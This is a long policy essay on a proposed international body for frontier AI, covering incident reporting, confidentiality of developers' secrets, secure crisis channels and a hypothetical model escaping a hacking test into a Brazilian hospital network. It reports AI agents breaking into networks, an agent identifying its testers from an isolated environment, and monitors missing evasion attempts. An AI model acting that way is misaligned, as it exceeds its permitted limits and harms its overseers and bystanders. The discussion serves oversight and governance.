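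The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details, and the FAA promises not to use the reports against the people who file them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The programme does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports in total, including over 100,000 a year in busy years.

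Nobody checks most of the reports that pilots file with NASA. The reports cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many pilots had the problem and did not report it. After NASA removes the names, its analysts cannot ask a pilot further questions. Some pilots presumably file mainly to avoid a penalty.

An embassy-like body could copy NASA's independence more easily than its anonymity. There are so few frontier developers that anyone who read that "a developer's agents broke into a model-sharing platform in July" would know which developer it was.

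The body would also have less to offer developers in return for information. Pilots report partly because the FAA promises not to punish them, although it could. An embassy-like body could not impose penalties, so governments would have to waive theirs. A waiver from California would be a weak incentive for a company with billions in revenue, because the maximum penalty under the state's frontier AI law is $1 million. A waiver from the EU's AI Office would be a stronger incentive, since the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover.

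The nuclear industry's system is a closer comparison because it deals with companies. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Nearly every company that runs a commercial nuclear power station belongs to it. Members share reports of mishaps through it. Teams of engineers from other companies also visit each station for a couple of weeks, watch people work, and give the operator a confidential list of what to improve. They had carried out more than 400 of these reviews by the end of 2009.

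WANO cannot make a member tell the truth. The Tokyo Electric Power Company belonged to it through the 1990s while falsifying safety inspection records at its reactors. A former General Electric inspector wrote to the Japanese government about the falsification in 2000, and the company admitted it two years later. Its Fukushima plant melted down in 2011 after a tsunami that the company had not adequately prepared for. WANO's members then agreed to more frequent reviews. The reviews are secret, so outsiders find it hard to judge how much good they do.

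Nuclear operators also have regulators who can close a plant, so they would have to answer many of the same questions anyway. WANO shows that companies will speak frankly to visitors who have no power over them when a regulator does. It is weaker evidence of what they would say if there were no such regulator. Frontier AI developers fall between these two cases, since they face a fairly strong regulator in the EU and a patchwork of state laws in the United States.

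OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, whereas a power company in France seldom competes with one in Japan. The developers' training plans and the capabilities of their unreleased models are among their most valuable secrets. They would probably talk more readily about safeguards and incidents, which are less useful to a rival. Plans also lose their value once a model is on sale, so a developer might share them a few weeks before release, as it already does with an AI security institute, but the body would then have little time to tell anyone what it thought.

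Arnold and Llerena warn that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that says nothing. The body could reduce this problem by asking every developer the same question and collecting all the answers on the same day, so that nobody had to go first. A developer could still refuse to answer, but its refusal would stand out, at least to the body's staff.

Liability might lead developers to describe incidents to the body's staff in conversation rather than in writing. The EU code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a victim's lawyer could still use the report in court, and the body's immunity would not cover the developer's own copy. The staff would learn most of what they needed from conversation, but they would have less of a written record to compare with what the developer told them a year later.

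Developers' lawyers would certainly raise concerns about American antitrust law. Competitors who exchange plans about products or output may be colluding, even if they do it through a third party. But the body would carry safety information from each developer to governments, and it would have no reason to tell one developer when another meant to release a model. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement about AI incidents would answer most of this objection, though it would not bind private plaintiffs or European regulators.

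**Selective disclosure** is harder to counter, because a company can be open about most things so that people believe it about the rest. OpenAI published a detailed report on Hugging Face but, according to Reuters' sources, kept quiet about the German wiki. The body's staff could compare a developer's account with what they heard from its contractors, former employees and the organisations its models had damaged, much as diplomats compare a minister's account with the opposition's. They could also ask each company the same questions every quarter and notice when an answer became vaguer. These methods work best when somebody outside the company already knows part of what happened. If a model misbehaved entirely inside its developer's network, the staff would probably hear about it only from an employee willing to risk their career.

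## Keeping what is learned confidential

If the developer in the Heron example answered every question from the body's staff, the body would hold a lot of information that others wanted. A rival company would want Heron's training plans. A criminal would want the list of weaknesses testers had found in Heron's safeguards, at least until somebody fixed them. A foreign intelligence service would want both, along with the names of the few engineers who can reach the model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards. The body would hold similar material on every other developer it dealt with, so a single break-in could expose most of the industry.

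Break-ins are also getting cheaper. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a simulated company network without human help in every completed run, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network was the institute's hardest, and its builders had not deliberately added a way in. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to take over its simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

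The conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. But a small international organisation could not assume that its own network was much better protected, and a government that attacked it with a model of its own would also switch off the safeguards.

A model that the body was testing could also threaten confidentiality. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute put an AI agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that, despite precautions, the agent identified the institute and one of its operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. If the body ran developers' models, it should do so on machines that held nothing else.

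### Whom the body would have to keep secrets from

It is harder to keep a developer's secrets from member states than from the public or other developers. Keeping them from the public mostly requires not publishing them. Keeping them from other developers requires separate files and discreet staff, which accountants manage when they audit competing firms. But the member states own the organisation, pay for it and choose its director, so they can reasonably ask what it knows. Some of them also have AI companies that compete with the developer, or intelligence services that would like to help those companies.

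A member state may try to steal confidential information as well as ask for it. Russia belongs to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and did in April 2018, when Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW in The Hague with a car full of equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

### How weapons inspectors handle secrets

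OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants, many of which belong to private companies that want to keep their processes secret. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may request only the information their task requires, and may not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to the treaty. Photographs and plans needed only to inspect one plant can stay locked up there. Staff at headquarters see confidential papers only if their work requires it, and as far as possible the papers do not identify the plant.

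The OPCW classifies confidential papers as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. Its confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017) bases the classification partly on how much harm disclosure could do to a state, a company or the treaty, and partly on how much advantage it could give somebody. The advantage test would suit AI well. Publishing the length of Heron's training run might look harmless, but it could save a competitor months of experiments.

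A state may mark anything it hands over as confidential, but it may not use the label to hide a breach of the treaty. It also cannot withhold the data that the treaty promises to every member, such as each country's declarations of its chemical activities. Governments therefore know before they join what other members will be able to see.

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The organisation must notify a country at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that country. The director must investigate any leak a member alleges, and can waive an employee's immunity in a serious case.

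The OPCW is not liable if its staff leak confidential information. AI developers would dislike that rule, but changing it would not help them much, because no international organisation could afford to compensate a company for the loss of a frontier model's weights. The body should therefore never hold model weights.

The IAEA's rules are similar. The model agreement it has used since the early 1970s forbids the agency to pass what it learns to other countries, except for specific information that its Board needs. The agreement also lets a government insist that inspectors read especially sensitive plant designs on the government's premises. The exception for the Board favours some members over others, because only 35 of the IAEA's 178 members sit on it. Wasil and colleagues explain that 13 of the 35 have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the rest are elected for two-year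 terms.

None of these rules prevents every leak. Confidential IAEA reports on Iran have regularly reached journalists on the day governments received them. In 2020 an OPCW inquiry found that two former inspectors who disagreed with the official conclusions about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, had breached their duty of confidentiality. An AI body could reduce the risk of such breaches by letting staff attach a written dissent to any finding, so they could record their disagreement without going to the press.

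### The UN commission in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It started without a proper budget, so it borrowed nearly all its staff and most of its equipment from governments.

By the later 1990s UNSCOM was using cameras to watch more than 300 Iraqi sites. Its inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996, with Iraq's consent, relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them to intercept the Iraqi army's messages. Most of the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons.

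According to Gellman's sources, Washington did not tell either of UNSCOM's two successive chairmen, a Swedish and an Australian diplomat, but the CIA told their American deputy. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American air force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge of the stations, who told UNSCOM very little about his work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

UNSCOM's leaders did know about another operation, in which scanners picked up the radio traffic of the Iraqi security services that were hiding weapons. The United States passed on the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* summarises press reports that this material helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

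The American government admitted to the scanners but would neither confirm nor deny the hidden antennas. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, doubted the antennas existed, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart. The evidence for the antennas is therefore the documents and anonymous officials Gellman relied on, though his account is detailed.

The spying made the inspections much harder to restart. It did not end them, because Iraq had already banned them in August 1998, five months before the first detailed reports of spying. Those reports made Iraq's complaints of espionage, which Washington had dismissed as propaganda, look at least partly true. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and in December 1999 the Security Council voted 11 to none to replace it with another commission, UNMOVIC, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained (United Nations, 1999).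 Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, and UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* records that Iraq worked on banned missiles while they were away.

American officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting arms control but thought discovery unlikely. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's offices. Britain intercepted his message and asked the National Security Agency (NSA) about it in May 1997. An intelligence service that could use the embassy-like body to plant something in an AI laboratory would probably weigh the risks in much the same way, and might be just as overconfident.

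UNMOVIC employed most of its staff directly and bought most of its own equipment. Its staff could not take instructions from any government. Under the plan published by the United Nations (2000), governments could give intelligence only to the chairman or to a single office, and the flow had to be "one-way only".

Independence made it harder for UNMOVIC to find experts. In its early years UNSCOM had received some of the best in the world free of charge, and few people know how to produce biological weapons in bulk. UNMOVIC still had to borrow a handful of specialists, including some who worked in communications, the kind of job the US government had allegedly used as cover.

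Governments would similarly offer an AI body free engineers, and developers would offer it free computing. It should turn down most of these offers. Staff would also want to use an AI model to read a developer's logs. Using OpenAI's service to analyse Anthropic's logs would send them to a competitor. An open-weight model on the body's own disconnected computers would be safer, though usually less capable.

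### Rules for an AI body

The body should collect only what a named task needs. After the Heron break-in, its staff would have to learn how the model got out, which systems it reached and whether other developers had the same fault. They would not need to know how the model was built or who its customers were. But it is hard to know in advance which facts will matter. In the summer of 2026, the fact that several developers used the same testing contractor turned out to matter, and an official who applied this rule strictly might have left the contractor's name out of her notes. If the body adopted the OPCW's ban on recording incidental observations, it would therefore need an exception for anything that looked seriously dangerous.

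Raw data should stay with the developer. An official could read the Heron logs in a room at the company and leave with an answer, such as "the test network was open to the internet from 2 to 20 May". To guard against the company secretly rewriting the logs later, she could also take a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters calculated from it that changes if anyone alters even one letter. She could not tell from the fingerprint whether the logs were complete when she first saw them. If the company ended its contract with the body, the staff would keep their notes and the fingerprint but could no longer open the file.

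The body would sort what it knew into tiers, each with its own readers. For the Heron break-in they might look like this:

| What the tier contains | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| An AI model got into a company's network during a test; how serious it was; what to check for | All member governments, at the same time |
| The names of the developer and the victim; technical traces of the intrusion | Portugal, the logistics company and the United States |
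| How the model got out; what it can do | Named members of the body's staff |
| Logs, code, full test results | The developer, and visiting staff on its premises |
| Weights | The developer only |

The tier for all members should contain nothing that would do much harm if published. If each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5 per cent with five readers, 40 per cent with 50 and 87 per cent with 200. A body with 40 members and five readers in each government would have 200 readers.

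The system should log every time someone opens a confidential file, and each developer should be able to see the log for its own files. If an official who worked on chip supply began reading reports about biological risks at midnight, somebody could ask him why. The log could not show what he later told others from memory. A spy could also use it to learn what the body was worried about, so it would need as much protection as the files. In Iraq, the alleged spies were the people who maintained the equipment, so the technicians who ran the body's computers should not be able to edit the log.

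Developers should be able to correct facts in a draft report but not its findings. The Heron developer might get five working days to fix a wrong date or point out a trade secret, though an urgent warning could not wait that long. Facts and findings are not always easy to separate. If the staff wrote that a monitoring system had missed a third of the attempts to evade it, the company might reply that the test was unfair, and the staff could print that reply beside the finding. But the company could also threaten to stop admitting the staff, and no confidentiality rule would prevent the staff from softening the next report to keep their access.

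### The dispute over copied models

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The advisory's title called the copying "industrial-scale". *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies named as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

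The agencies said the copying had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and broke the American companies' terms of use. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to its own technology.

The risk of distillation is a weak reason for an American developer to tell nothing to a body that China had joined, though a developer could cite this dispute to justify doing so. Distillation uses the answers that a model gives to its customers, and a company can collect those by buying subscriptions, whether or not the developer speaks to the body. The body would not need to store such answers in bulk, and it should not collect developers' methods of detecting distillation.

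The dispute is better evidence of motive. If the accusation is true, at least six companies wanted American capabilities enough to go to a lot of trouble for them, and some might next try to get secrets from the body's staff. A closer precedent is the Justice Department's 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions. He allegedly took them while working at a developer with a far larger security budget than the body would have.

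Chinese developers would have their own reasons to withhold information. If Alibaba told the body's staff which chips it had used to train a model, American officials would want to know whether any of those chips had reached China in breach of export controls. Developers in both countries would probably say more about incidents than about hardware or plans.

### When some members see less

In the Heron example, Portugal would learn more than Japan because the model had broken into a Portuguese company. Most governments could accept that, since the next victim might be in their own country. But the rule would work only if it applied to everyone. If Heron had broken into a Chinese logistics company instead, Beijing would be entitled to the developer's name and the traces of the intrusion, and the American developer would have to agree to that before any intrusion happened.

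Sorting members by how far developers trusted them would be much more damaging. If Britain routinely read files that China could not, China would have little reason to let the staff into Alibaba. Closing the upper tiers to all governments, including the American one, would be safer. The United States would lose little, at least on American models, because it already reviews them itself.

Countries without developers would then get the staff's judgements without most of the evidence. Those judgements would still be useful to Kenya, which needs to know whether a model is safe to use in its hospitals and doesn't need the training logs. But Kenya and every other member would have to trust the staff. UNMOVIC had a panel of outside commissioners who reviewed its reports before they went to the Security Council. They served as individuals, but some still voiced their governments' concerns. An AI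 body could let three or four such reviewers read the confidential files and tell members only whether the evidence supported the findings. Each reviewer could also leak the files and would be an obvious target for recruitment.

Sometimes the staff may learn something that members urgently need to know but the developer wants to keep quiet, for example that an unreleased model has escaped and is spreading through hospital networks. Developers would stop talking to the staff if they broke a promise of secrecy to warn people, but if they kept it and patients died, governments would have good reason to close the body. The contract with each developer should therefore let the director warn all members without the developer's consent if waiting would probably lead to deaths. The contract might require the director to give the developer an hour's notice and leave its name out of the warning, though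 the developer should understand before signing that people would probably guess the name within a day.

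## Secure communication about AI incidents

A director who decides to warn every member about an escaped model still has to reach them. She would use the body's incident channel, and each message on it would need four properties:

- Only the intended recipients can read it.
- They can prove who sent it.
- It arrives during a crisis, when ordinary networks may be down or under attack.
- Somebody with the authority to act reads it in time.

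Engineers can largely keep messages private, prove who sent them and deliver them reliably. To prove its identity, each member would create a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. It would keep the private key on a small offline device and give the public key to the other members in person. The device uses the private key to calculate a signature from the text of a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the text, and the check fails if even one word has changed.

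AI makes it more important to prove who sent a message. Software can now imitate a minister's voice on the telephone, and a model that had broken into a ministry could send emails from real accounts. A person should therefore have to press a button on the device that signs messages before it signs anything.

Getting the right person to read the message depends on staffing and politics, and this is where crisis lines have failed most often.

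### Crisis lines between rivals

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams through Western Union. Lawfare quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that his staff "could only pray" the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. The two governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teleprinters, not a red telephone, to exchange encrypted text, which gave translators time to work and left less room for misunderstanding than a conversation. Operators tested the line every hour, with the Americans sending passages of Shakespeare and Mark Twain and the Soviets sending Chekhov.

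The first crisis message came on 5 June 1967, the opening day of the Six Day War. The American end of the line was in the Pentagon, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later recalled that a duty officer rang him to ask what to do with the message. McNamara had to have the line connected to the White House. The two leaders then exchanged about 20 messages in a week. When Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the planes leaving his aircraft carriers were going to help the ship. Moscow could check this because Soviet vessels nearby could see where the planes went.

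The hotline carried messages equally well in December 1979, when President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but his protest achieved nothing. Soviet troops had just killed Afghanistan's leader, yet Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital. Their duty officers exchange notices in fixed formats about missile launches and other military activity. Under the New START treaty alone, they exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023. An unusual message therefore reaches someone who handles messages from the other country every day. In 2013 the United States and Russia began to allow messages about cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 American officials used the link to warn Russia against interfering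 in the presidential election. When Russia stopped sending New START notices in 2023, it said it would still announce ballistic missile launches under an older agreement.

A message can also reach the right country without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995 scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. President Yeltsin opened the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike.

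Partly to prevent such mistakes, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed in 2000 to set up a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would watch early-warning data side by side. It never opened. Officials could not agree on who would be liable for accidents or whether Russia could tax the equipment, and then relations got worse. A temporary version had already worked around New Year 2000, when Russian officers sat with Americans in Colorado in case the millennium bug disrupted either side's computers. American sensors picked up short-range missiles that Russia was firing at Chechnya, and nobody mistook them for anything else.

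American officials have had more trouble reaching China. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they could not get through to their counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2001, when an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, calls went unanswered for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that the crisis lines had "just rung in an empty room".

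The telephones worked each time, but Chinese officials seem reluctant to talk until their leaders have settled on a position, and refusing a call also shows displeasure. Beijing said in 2023 that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Relations later improved. Pacific Forum (2024) reports that practically no channel was active in spring 2023 apart from meetings of the most senior officials, while more than 20 dialogue frameworks existed by late 2024. But a channel that depends on good relations may be unavailable when somebody needs it.

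### Networks with many members

After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for more than two days. It announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. By the end of September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A member must promptly warn any country that may be affected by radiation from an accident, directly or through the IAEA, and say what happened, when and where. Each member names a contact point that is available day and night. The IAEA relays messages through a secure website and runs drills to check that the contact points answer.

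None of this helps if the country with the accident stays silent. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked its members where it had come from, and none reported an accident. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear plant, whose operator denied that anything had gone wrong. An AI incident might be easier to conceal because it leaves no radioactive cloud for other countries to detect. Even the victim may have some logs but not know whose model produced them.

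INTERPOL, the international police organisation, has run an encrypted network since 2003 that now links police in 196 countries. Each country's national bureau can write to one, several or all of the others. Standard formats let officers quickly see what a colleague abroad wants. No country has to act on a message. A red notice, for example, asks police to find and provisionally arrest someone, but each country decides what legal weight to give it. Constant use gives members a reason to staff their bureaus. But a genuine sender can still abuse the system. Some governments have requested red notices against dissidents, so INTERPOL set up a special team in 2016 to review requests.

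### The American and Chinese channel

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication line for AI incidents. Their governments had held no official talks on AI between May 2024 and that month, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) and Tsinghua CISS, a security policy centre in Beijing.

The two governments' statements are nearly identical. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announces a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a wider AI dialogue, with the next exchange "in November". The American version, quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has "SI incidents" and "by November". SI stands for "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial"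 makes the intelligence sound fake. The difference in terms may be only a matter of taste, but a Chinese official could reasonably report a crash caused by a simple driving system as an AI incident, and an American official might not see why it was reported.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese and US militaries also plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. If an AI model disabled a radar, officials would have to know whether to use the AI safety line or the military one.

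The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said the most about the AI channel, but his two descriptions of it set different thresholds. On 20 September he proposed a system for incidents that could threaten national security, Lim and Kok report. On 10 November he described a direct channel for "serious incidents" and said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A severe failure of a hospital's computers could meet the second threshold but not the first.

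By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the line, which incidents they would report, or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack if the two lack shared criteria and an agreed way to respond. Chinese commentators had raised similar questions. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the November talks should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do about a government that fails to report. An embassy-like body without coercive power could help with all of these except penalizing a government that fails to report.

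It is unclear whether the November talks took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention the incident channel. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column on what the two countries should discuss next, still gave November as the date for the next round. Officials may have met without announcing it, or counted the presidents' meeting as the talks.

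Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled partly on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea, which began in 1998. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Even so, China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024.

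Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that has designed CATALINK, a hotline for many countries intended mainly for nuclear crises. Leaders would use simple devices to send one another short encrypted messages, and the system could switch between several kinds of network if some failed. The designers want the technology to be open, so that each government can inspect it and need not trust a rival's equipment.

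CATALINK would do well at keeping messages private, proving who sent them and delivering them. It would also send the message directly to a leader, which might have made McNamara's telephone call unnecessary. But a president is the wrong person to tell about most AI incidents, because the response depends on technical knowledge, such as which server a hospital should unplug.

### A two-country line or a switchboard

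The channel between the United States and China leaves out every country without a frontier developer. In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service, though the company reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Australia is not part of the channel, so its ministers would have to hope that the US government told them about such an incident, or set up their own channel.

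If 40 countries each wanted a direct line to all the others, they would need 780 lines. With an embassy-like body as a switchboard, each would need only one. The body's duty officers would also maintain the list of contacts, which goes out of date whenever a contact changes jobs.

For most pairs of countries, a switchboard would probably be faster than a direct line. Relaying a message through it might add 15 minutes, but finding the right official in an unfamiliar government on a Saturday could take all day. Washington and Beijing should keep their own line for messages about whether an attack is under way, which they would not want to send through anyone else. A second route would also be useful if hackers or an AI model disabled the switchboard.

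A neutral sender might be more likely to get an answer from Beijing. Taking a call from the American defence secretary after a collision can look like giving in, whereas a technical notice from a duty officer in, say, Geneva commits nobody to anything. China would also offend 38 other members if it stopped answering the switchboard to punish the United States. An official who was waiting for instructions would still not reply, but might warn the hospitals.

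The switchboard's staff could check only the messages they could read. Two governments might want to exchange messages that the body could forward but not read. But a few duty officers should be able to read incident alerts, so that they could translate them, ask for missing details and decide who else needed to know.

Those officers could also filter out false alarms. Suppose that members' developers notice 1,000 odd events a year, of which ten are serious, and that a reporting rule picks up nine of the ten but also 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The channel would carry about 59 alerts a year, 50 of them false. An official who had dealt with the first 20 might reasonably leave the next one until morning. If the duty officers spent half an hour checking each alert by telephone before forwarding it, and removed 40 of the false ones, nearly half of the rest would be serious, but every genuine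 warning would arrive half an hour later. When lives might be at risk, the officers should forward the alert at once, marked "unconfirmed", and check it afterwards.

A two-country line has fewer false alarms because it has fewer senders, but each false alarm could be more dangerous. Chinese officials might see an American warning about a Chinese model as an accusation, especially while the two governments are arguing about copied models.

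Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks the American and Chinese plan is missing the private sector. Developers are usually the first to learn that one of their models has escaped. Under that plan, they would presumably tell their own government, which would decide whether to tell the other. The nuclear convention and INTERPOL also rely on governments and police to send messages. Computer security specialists are less strict about who can take part. Since 1990, incident response teams from companies, universities and governments have exchanged warnings through an association called FIRST. But FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, so politics can affect membership even in a network of engineers.

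An embassy-like body should let developers send alerts directly, with a copy to their home government. The US government might accept this for incidents that could endanger life. The Chinese government would probably insist on approving anything Alibaba sent abroad, which would make warnings about Chinese models slower than those about American ones. The founders could ask every government to promise an answer within an hour.

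The threshold for an alert should be easy for a tired engineer to apply. One workable rule is to send an alert when a model has acted outside its operator's intended limits and has reached, or may reach, a computer in another country. The sender would not have to know yet whether the model had harmed or deceived anyone. A higher alert level would cover danger to life or an incident that was still spreading. The levels should match whatever severity scale governments adopt, perhaps the one OpenAI proposed in September, so that engineers do not have to translate between two scales.

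### A model in a hospital network

Suppose a Californian developer is testing the hacking skills of a model called Osprey on a Friday evening. The hours in the table start when Osprey gets into the network of a hospital group in Recife, in north-eastern Brazil, where it is midnight. In this example, the body exists and Brazil, the United States and the developer all use its channel.

| Hour | What should happen | Where it could stall |
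|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Osprey leaves its test environment and enters the hospitals' network | Nobody has noticed |
| 3:00 | The computers that schedule operations fail, and the night technicians suspect criminals | They restart the machines and tell nobody |
| 5:00 | The developer's monitoring flags odd traffic, and an engineer stops the test | She files it as a bug for Monday |
| 6:00 | Her colleagues trace the traffic to Recife | A lawyer asks them to put nothing in writing |
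| 7:00 | The developer sends an alert to the body, with a copy to Washington | Washington asks the developer to wait |
| 7:15 | The duty officer checks the signature and rings the engineer back | The engineer has gone to bed |
| 7:20 | The officer forwards the alert to Brazil and sends other members a version without names | Brazil's contact point is closed at weekends |
| 8:00 | A Brazilian official confirms receipt and rings the hospitals | The receptionist takes the call for a scam |
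| 8:30 | The hospitals disconnect the affected servers and work on paper | Managers refuse to switch off systems that patients depend on |
| 10:00 | Engineers in California and Recife talk directly, with an interpreter | The developer worries about being sued |

The alert the developer sends at hour seven should fit on one page. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), three hours ahead of Recife.

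| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Real incident, not an exercise. First message |
| Sent | Saturday, 10:00 |
| Sender | The developer's name and digital signature |
| Urgency | Possible danger to life. Please confirm receipt within 30 minutes |
| What happened | An AI model left a test and entered computers belonging to a hospital group in Recife |
| Network addresses | Those the model used, and those it reached |
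| When | From about 03:00 |
| Is it still active? | We stopped the test at 08:02. We cannot yet rule out copies or other programs left behind |
| Did anyone order it? | No. The test had a simulated target |
| What we don't know | Whether it changed or deleted anything; whether any patients have come to harm |
| What to do now | Disconnect the scheduling servers, change administrators' passwords, keep all logs |
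| Who else knows | The US government and the body's duty officer |
| Contact | A named engineer, with a direct telephone number |

The first alert should include a field for what is still unknown. Without it, an engineer may hesitate to write "we don't know" in an official message and might spend three hours finding out. The alert should also promise a second one, perhaps two hours later, with corrections.

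The time when the test stopped may be the most valuable entry, because Brazil can check it. If the hospitals' logs show that the traffic ended at 08:02, the Brazilians have some reason to believe the other entries. Later traffic could mean that the entry was a lie or that the developer missed a copy of Osprey.

The body could reduce some delays by making arrangements before an incident. Developers could approve the alert form and choose who may send it, so that an urgent alert doesn't have to wait for a lawyer. Under the EU code, an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and governments could extend that rule to alerts. Hospitals could keep a phone number for checking whether an official who calls them is genuine.

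Brazil could also start the process itself. If the technicians had reported the failure at hour three, Brazil's contact point could have sent an alert about an unknown intruder, and the duty officer could have asked every frontier developer whether it was running a hacking test. The Californian company might then have found Osprey before its own monitoring did. This would require hospitals to report computer failures within minutes, which few do.

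If the hospitals were in Chengdu instead, officials in Beijing would see somebody in California breaking into Chinese hospitals. Tsinghua CISS warns that governments could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation. A message saying that nobody had ordered the intrusion would reassure Beijing only a little, since an attacker would write the same thing. Beijing would want technical evidence and confirmation from Washington over the direct line, but American officials might not know enough to confirm the account for several hours. In the meantime, the embassy-like body could pass on the addresses and the instructions for the hospitals, which the Chinese technicians could use whether or not their government believed the explanation.

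The duty officers could look for weak points by sending each member a drill at an awkward hour and timing how long it takes someone with the power to disconnect a network to reply. They should give each government its own result and tell the others only the average. Publishing a ranking might lead the slowest members to hire night staff, but they might also stop taking part in the drills.

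## Supporting multilateral agreements on AI

Governments could also learn from drills like these which parts of a future agreement might work, long before anyone signed it. An embassy-like body cannot make states want an agreement, but those that do want one need help with seven tasks, roughly in this order: agreeing on the facts, defining terms, drafting options, assisting small delegations, testing verification, keeping records and reviewing the result.

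### What negotiators need

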